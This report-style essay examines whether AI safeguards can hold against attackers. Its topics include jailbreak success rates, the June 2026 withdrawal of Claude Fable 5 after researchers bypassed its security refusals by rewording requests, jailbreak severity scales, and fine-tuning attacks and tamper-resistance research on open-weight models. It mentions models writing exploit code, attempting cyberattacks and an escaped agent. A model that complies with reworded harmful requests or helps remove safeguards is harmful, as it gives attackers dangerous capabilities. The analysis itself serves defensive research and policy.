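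Other models may be even easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found in May 2026 that attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area tested, including biological weapons. DeepSeek also releases the model's weights, which lets people remove its safeguards altogether.

The argument is strongest when several models can do the job equally well, and weaker when only the most capable model in the world can, because the attacker has no substitute. That model's safeguards matter a great deal, but perhaps for only a few months, until a less protected competitor catches up. An attacker who tries several services also leaves records at each, although companies would need to share those records to see the whole pattern.

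Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells had trained one another in jailbreaking. This supports the reach claim, at least for models with weak safeguards, because one skilled person can teach a method to others who could not have found it themselves.

### Repairs depend on the developer

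A company must learn about a jailbreak and decide that it matters before fixing it. Researchers who find jailbreaks may hesitate to report them because looking for harmful answers breaks many companies' terms of use. Developers also react very differently to the reports they get. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable and do not promise to act. In the interview, Gleave recalled that one developer called a serious universal jailbreak "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar finding as its highest priority.

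A common scale for rating jailbreaks might reduce these disagreements. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one modelled on the system that software companies use to rate security flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. The ratings would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first but would not oblige them to fix any.

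### Are defenders gaining?

Gleave spent a decade studying attacks on AI systems and for most of that time thought defenders would lose. He now believes defenders have the advantage in one important case: preventing a hosted language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. Earlier research often concerned image classifiers, which an attacker could fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. To get detailed help from a language model, an attacker needs it to understand the harmful request and then write thousands of words without any monitor recognising what they are about, which gives defenders many chances to stop it.

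Davies is less optimistic. He agrees that some safeguards have improved greatly, but says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. He thinks developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that could generate universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

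These views conflict less than they appear to. Davies mainly describes what a skilled and well-funded team can do, and the evidence strongly supports him, since such teams have continued to jailbreak models. Gleave compares the effort and expense of attack with those of defence, and there the evidence since 2025 favours defenders of the best-protected models. Experts now need hours or weeks to jailbreak these models, where they once needed minutes, and Anthropic's classifiers have become cheaper to run while blocking fewer harmless requests. The claim that attackers have the advantage in effort and expense is therefore false for these models so far, though the record covers less than two years and automated attacks could reverse the trend by making rare skills unnecessary.

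As jailbreaks take more work to find, the contest will also become harder to observe. When anyone could find a jailbreak in 10 minutes, people posted them online for fun, and developers could read the posts and fix the flaws. A jailbreak that takes an expert several weeks to find is worth keeping secret or selling, like an undisclosed flaw in ordinary software. A determined attacker could use it quietly for months, as SlySoft did with its spare Blu-ray key, while the safeguards seemed, from public reports, to be working.

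## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later it switched the model off for every customer, after researchers at Amazon got past some of its safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. Companies usually handle jailbreaks in private, so outsiders rarely have dates for a whole cycle of break, response and repair.

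Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to block public access to abilities the underlying model still had. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the staff working on this problem in the month before launch.

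### From release to withdrawal and back

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
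| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers reworded the request. It identified several flaws and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

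At least five other companies raised concerns with senior officials within a day, according to a summary of Axios's reporting by PixelMind AI. The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the company refused. The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

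The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

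*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could bypass the guardrails and misuse the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the warning had come from a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had.

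Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws when given the same material. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need from AI. According to Fortune (2026), she thought the bypass was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic had chosen her to review the report, so she was not a fully independent judge. Willison, who had no such role, took the same view but relied on her account.

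Support for the government's view came mainly from the companies that raised concerns. Amazon's warning deserves some weight because the company sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and loses business when they are unavailable. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas and mention this one as an example, but they do not say that the shutdown was justified.

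Anthropic's comparison does not show whether the same rewording would also have unlocked help with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. If weaker models could find the known and planted flaws, the test was too easy to reveal that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but officials could not have established this in the day or so before they acted. Their uncertainty was a good reason to investigate urgently, but a weaker reason to remove the model, since other models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

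### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look innocent but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. Requests are actually dangerous from about 70, but the company blocks everything above 50, so the margin runs from 50 to 70. A rewording that lowers scores by 15 points gets a request past the classifier if it drops from 60 to 45, but the classifier still blocks a dangerous request that drops from 80 to 65. The rewording does bypass the classifier, but only for requests that the company would have preferred to allow.

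Anthropic later published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use for computer security:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
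| Benign | Debugging; fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow, with some mistakes |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the two lower-risk categories. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Weaker models could write the same demonstration, which suggests that it did little harm, but Fable 5 had still arguably produced something that Anthropic says it blocks.

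A wide margin also makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret. The more harmless requests a company blocks, the more of them users can unlock and report as jailbreaks. Reported jailbreaks could therefore rise even as the model becomes safer.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

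The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Later in July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Fable 5's safeguards had withstood FAR.AI's tests, which is better evidence about the safeguards in general.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose 100 in every million coding requests attempt the bypass, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.2% of the rest. It would stop about 99 of the 100 attempts and interrupt about 2,000 harmless requests, or about 20 for each attempt stopped.

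The switch to Opus 4.8 makes these mistakes less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But most of them still affect specialists, as with the biology safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how the classifier switched the writer's conversation to Opus 4.8 while he or she was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

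### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even expert attackers |
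| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total score determines which of five levels a jailbreak receives: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

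Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let an AI model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because attackers would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 if it led a model to the flaw today, because every security scanner already detects it.

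A safeguard on a leading model may therefore need to hold only until other tools catch up. But CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, not the total danger, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean the world has become safer. If a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of the protected model would add little and their scores would fall, even though attackers would have easier access to the same abilities.

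The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Amazon's technique was easy to use and soon widely known, but it would rate only CJS-0 if assessors accepted that weaker models could do the same work and scored its capability gain as zero. That rating may be right, but Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and, with a product at stake, had an obvious reason to emphasise what other models can do.

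Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about companies owning the standard for their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. The author is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, but the concern is reasonable. The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's November scale, which Ferreira described, closely resemble the first three CJS axes. The scale comes from an industry group rather than one company, but the group's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it would rate.

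Resilient Cyber also objects that a severity score leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The security industry learned this from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US government agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to the internet. The government has since switched to an approach that considers such factors.

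### Who can report a jailbreak

Amazon's chief executive could phone the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, but an independent researcher who finds one may struggle to get a reply from the developer. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can stop them from discussing jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them. It also doesn't clearly allow them to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, so a jailbreak fixed at one company may still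 work elsewhere.

After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that concern computer security. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that government pressure made Anthropic more open here, since the weapons covered by its closed programme are at least as dangerous.

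Some secrecy is necessary because attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer repairs it. Software companies have long handled this by asking researchers to wait a few months before publishing. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to do the same for AI. It would rate each jailbreak, tell all affected developers at once and publish how quickly they fix the problems. Google argues that such programmes are a poor fit because repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but Anthropic's repair in under three weeks suggests that a narrow jailbreak can sometimes be fixed quickly.

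### Switching a model off

Anthropic could respond in ways that the makers of DVDs and consoles could not. It withdrew the model from all users on the day the order arrived, and when Fable 5 came back, every user got the new classifier at once. Nobody could stay on the vulnerable version, whereas PlayStation owners can keep a jailbreak by refusing an update. However, anyone who had used the bypass before the withdrawal kept the answers they had received.

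The withdrawal may also have taken very little from attackers. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, and Anthropic's evidence indicates that it could find every flaw in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit. The shutdown protected the public only if the bypass could have unlocked something more dangerous than that, as the government feared.

Legitimate users lost much more. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a tenth of the useful life of a model that stays competitive for six months. Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though Anthropic had given it only to partners it trusted. Anthropic could have kept serving many of these customers if it had been able to verify nationality, but it would have had to ask them all to prove who they were.

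The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Earlier controls had targeted hardware, such as AI chips. One person told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a process set out in law.

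The government's influence soon extended beyond Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it.

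Without a public standard, developers cannot know which jailbreaks might lead to another shutdown. They may respond by blocking even more requests that are harmless, or by discouraging researchers from looking for jailbreaks. A competitor could also gain from reporting a minor bypass as a major one. The government can shut down a model this way only while its developer controls every copy, which the developer no longer does once people have downloaded the weights.

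## Open-weight models

On 27 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, according to F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). Moonshot therefore cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. If someone finds a dangerous flaw next year, Moonshot can correct its own copy, but everyone who saved the original will still have it.

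### What a developer gives up

Much of the recent progress in protecting hosted models has come from layers around the model, such as classifiers, monitors that read its reasoning, and account bans. Whoever runs a downloaded model can do so without any of these, even if the developer publishes an excellent classifier alongside the weights. The developer also sees none of the conversations, so it can't notice someone asking for help with a weapon week after week, and it has no account to ban.

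Repairing the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded is also hard. Nintendo had a similar problem with the faulty boot code in Switches it had already sold, but it could keep modified consoles off its online service. A language model's developer can't do the same, because a downloaded model runs without the developer's servers.

That leaves the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, usually refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that basic techniques remove these cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The work takes some experience with training models, but one experienced person can post the altered file for everyone else, which makes this break more reusable than most. People regularly publish "uncensored" versions of popular models. Davies's team at AISI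 had seen the time needed to jailbreak hosted models rise from minutes to hours, but Davies reported much less progress where attackers have the weights.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many people therefore use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add classifiers and ban customers. But a determined user can rent a server and run the model on it directly, or wait for a smaller model that is as capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best AI models within a year.

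### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Developers who can't control what people do with the weights might still be able to make the safeguards very hard to train away. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model to remove a safeguard. It then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would have made less progress, while training the model to keep its ordinary abilities. The researchers used TAR to restrict knowledge about weapons and to strengthen refusals, and described it as the first method to withstand their own tests.

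Real attackers don't have to behave like the simulated ones. Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the tests could make TAR and a similar defence fail (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model with special defences, including TAR. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each, or about 360 attempts per model. They then took the most harmful result among the attempts that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but were no longer capable of helping.

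An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Attacks pushed every model's score above 0.74, including that of the model with TAR. Taking the worst of 360 attempts is a sensible standard for open weights, because whoever finds a setting that works can share the result. It is still a severe standard, since a casual attacker would try far fewer.

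Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of how well defences resist retraining. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, each one small update to the weights, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in outsiders' tests.

Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases, researchers brought it back by retraining the model on only ten unrelated examples. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of preventing a model from learning a chosen ability from new data, even one it never had. After what happened with TAR, a defence like this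 deserves little trust until people other than its inventors have attacked it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Attackers can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

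The models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text. Earlier defences, added after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside open weights.

But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the roughly 550 billion on which the models first trained. An attacker could go well beyond the tested amount for far less than the cost of training a new model. Finding enough text may be harder than paying for the computation, since 300 million tokens is equivalent to more than 2,000 books.

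When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the models could use it. Someone with the right documents therefore doesn't need to retrain the model.

How much this matters depends on whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can find and understand the right documents. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without that knowledge may be poor at research. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody has tested this directly in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped models from using supplied information, but retraining removed that protection. An attacker who retrains the model and supplies documents can therefore still get past filtering combined with unlearning.

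Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering is also better suited to biological weapons, which require specialised knowledge that most users never need, than to hacking, which depends largely on programming skill that no developer wants to leave out.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

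A developer that can't make a safeguard last can assume that users will remove it and estimate how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and computer security. For biology, they gave it a web browser, so the test covered the outside information that defeats filtering.

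Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but outside data make its comparison with existing models more credible. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which anyone could already download in July 2025, scores about 146.

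This kind of test shows what a skilled team can get out of a model with the methods available at the time. Better methods may appear after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model. The test is still more informative than measuring how often the unmodified model refuses. Such testing was also unusual when gpt-oss was released. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models thoroughly with the safeguards removed.

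### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The most capable models have consistently been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

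The table compares Raschka's results with those from Epoch AI, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). It also includes an earlier CAISI result from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source | Open model | Ability measured | Lag |
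|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days at release |
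| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days at release |

Part of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private questions. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Its own four-month average also counts an open model as having caught up when its score is close to the closed model's, and would rise to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be further behind in real use than 64 days suggests.

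The lag in computer security hasn't shrunk steadily either. AISI's estimate of 4–7 months was shorter than the 6–10 months it had measured for open models released in most of 2025. But closed models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, which open models had not yet matched. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 and closed models on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

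Open-weight models usually have weaker safeguards than closed models, even before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's security tasks, the testers simply repeated the request a few times.

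F5 Labs, which sells AI security products, ranked GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models for capability in August but 24th for security. Open models did not always rank below closed ones for security. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra came fifth and the closed Grok 4.5 came last, so developers of open models could evidently do better. But a better score would mostly mean that someone running the model on their own computer had to do a little more work to get a first harmful answer.

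### The lag as time to prepare

Safeguards on games and consoles worked until someone broke them. Safeguards on a closed AI model can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until someone breaks them or an open model acquires the same ability, whichever comes first. Even perfect safeguards on the closed model would not delay the open one. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

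The useful lag here is the 64 days between 1 September 2026, when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of general ability, and 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Raschka's figure of 93 days is longer only because it runs to 3 December, 29 days after the release.

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a new kind of flaw in software that runs on a million machines. Developers take 30 days to find and fix the flaws with the model's help. Every 30 days after that, half of the machines that are still unpatched install the fixes.

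| Time before an open model can do the same | Machines still exposed | If the work starts 30 days late |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | 456,000 | 912,000 |
| 195 days (Epoch AI's estimate for computer security) | 22,000 | 44,000 |

The 195-day figure is the better guide here because it measures the relevant skill. A six-month lag could make a large difference, but only if people act quickly, since each month of delay doubles the number of exposed machines. Defenders can also gain time by getting the closed model before the public does. If trusted companies had received it 60 days early, as some did with Claude Mythos, about 114,000 machines would be exposed in the 64-day case instead of 456,000.

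The example is too optimistic in one respect, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. For flaws like these, slow updaters have no safe period once the fix is public, however far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

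### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can shorten the lag by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This requires a large number of responses but not the stronger model's weights. The copy is imperfect and lacks the classifiers and monitoring used with the original.

In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Reuters, which saw the letter, reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) that the operators allegedly had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

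That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many ordinary customers use Claude more than that, so a usage limit on each account would not have helped much. A deposit like the one Gleave proposed, meant to make banned accounts expensive to replace, would not have helped much either. At $50 each, 25,000 deposits would total $1.25 million, which Alibaba could easily afford, though it could ruin an amateur.

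On 25 June, the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by the time the article was published.

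Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges.

It is unclear how much of open models' progress comes from copying. They would probably catch up without it, though later, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that hosted models refuse many such requests, leaving a copier few good examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous skills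 to open ones. They may not stop it, though. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning* cites research from 2026 suggesting that even a protected model's permitted answers can help bring out harmful abilities in another model.

### When release adds little risk

The permanence that worries safety researchers is also one of the main reasons people want open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. A business can build on one without the risk that a developer or government will switch it off, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agent.

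Open models are cheaper too. On security tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Researchers also need weights to study how models work inside, and some of AISI's safety research depends on them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for developers to invest much more in safeguards for open models, but it also describes making powerful models widely available as a meaningful contribution to research and innovation.

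Developers have commercial reasons to keep releasing model weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the model's weights let other companies run it on their own machines, so Moonshot could compete with American rivals without owning as many chips.

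The risk of releasing a model depends on what people can already download. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index, came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, it gave attackers very little they didn't already have, and withholding it would have denied users an American alternative while protecting almost nobody.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Only four publicly released models had done this in earlier tests, all of them closed. The simulated network had no defenders and was easier to attack than a well-protected real one, but Kimi K3's release still gave everyone an ability that developers could previously monitor and withdraw.

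Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide a large change. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, every developer can truthfully say its model added little, even though the chance has risen by 20 points. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities, tested with the safeguards removed as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would catch this. But it would bind only the developers who accept it, and an attacker needs just one sufficiently capable model from a developer who doesn't. Governments that want to slow such developers have mostly tried to limit their supply of chips.

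## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are less vulnerable to reusable methods of circumvention than safeguards on films, games or model weights, because chips can't be downloaded. One person can post a cracked game or an uncensored model for everyone else, but a smuggler who gets 1,000 chips into China has to buy, hide and ship another 1,000 to supply the next customer. Smugglers can reuse a route or a shell company, and any company can use a legal loophole once somebody notices it, but both still have to obtain each additional chip.

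Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. It can do this because American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the world's best AI chips, and the Asian factories that make them rely on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. In this arms race, BIS is the defender, and the attackers are Chinese AI companies and their suppliers, many of whom break no law.

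### How the rules measure a chip

BIS mainly uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same score.

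Exporting a chip above the limit requires a licence. BIS reviews applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it almost never approves them. Exporters also have to check who the buyer is. In May 2025, according to the research firm Kharon, BIS told companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify what buyers said about themselves.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later a similar version of the H100 called the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition and added limits based on a chip's performance relative to its size. Nvidia then designed the H20,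 whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density.

| Chip | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

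The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training models, but its disadvantage was smaller for running them. Its memory is faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can generate answers.

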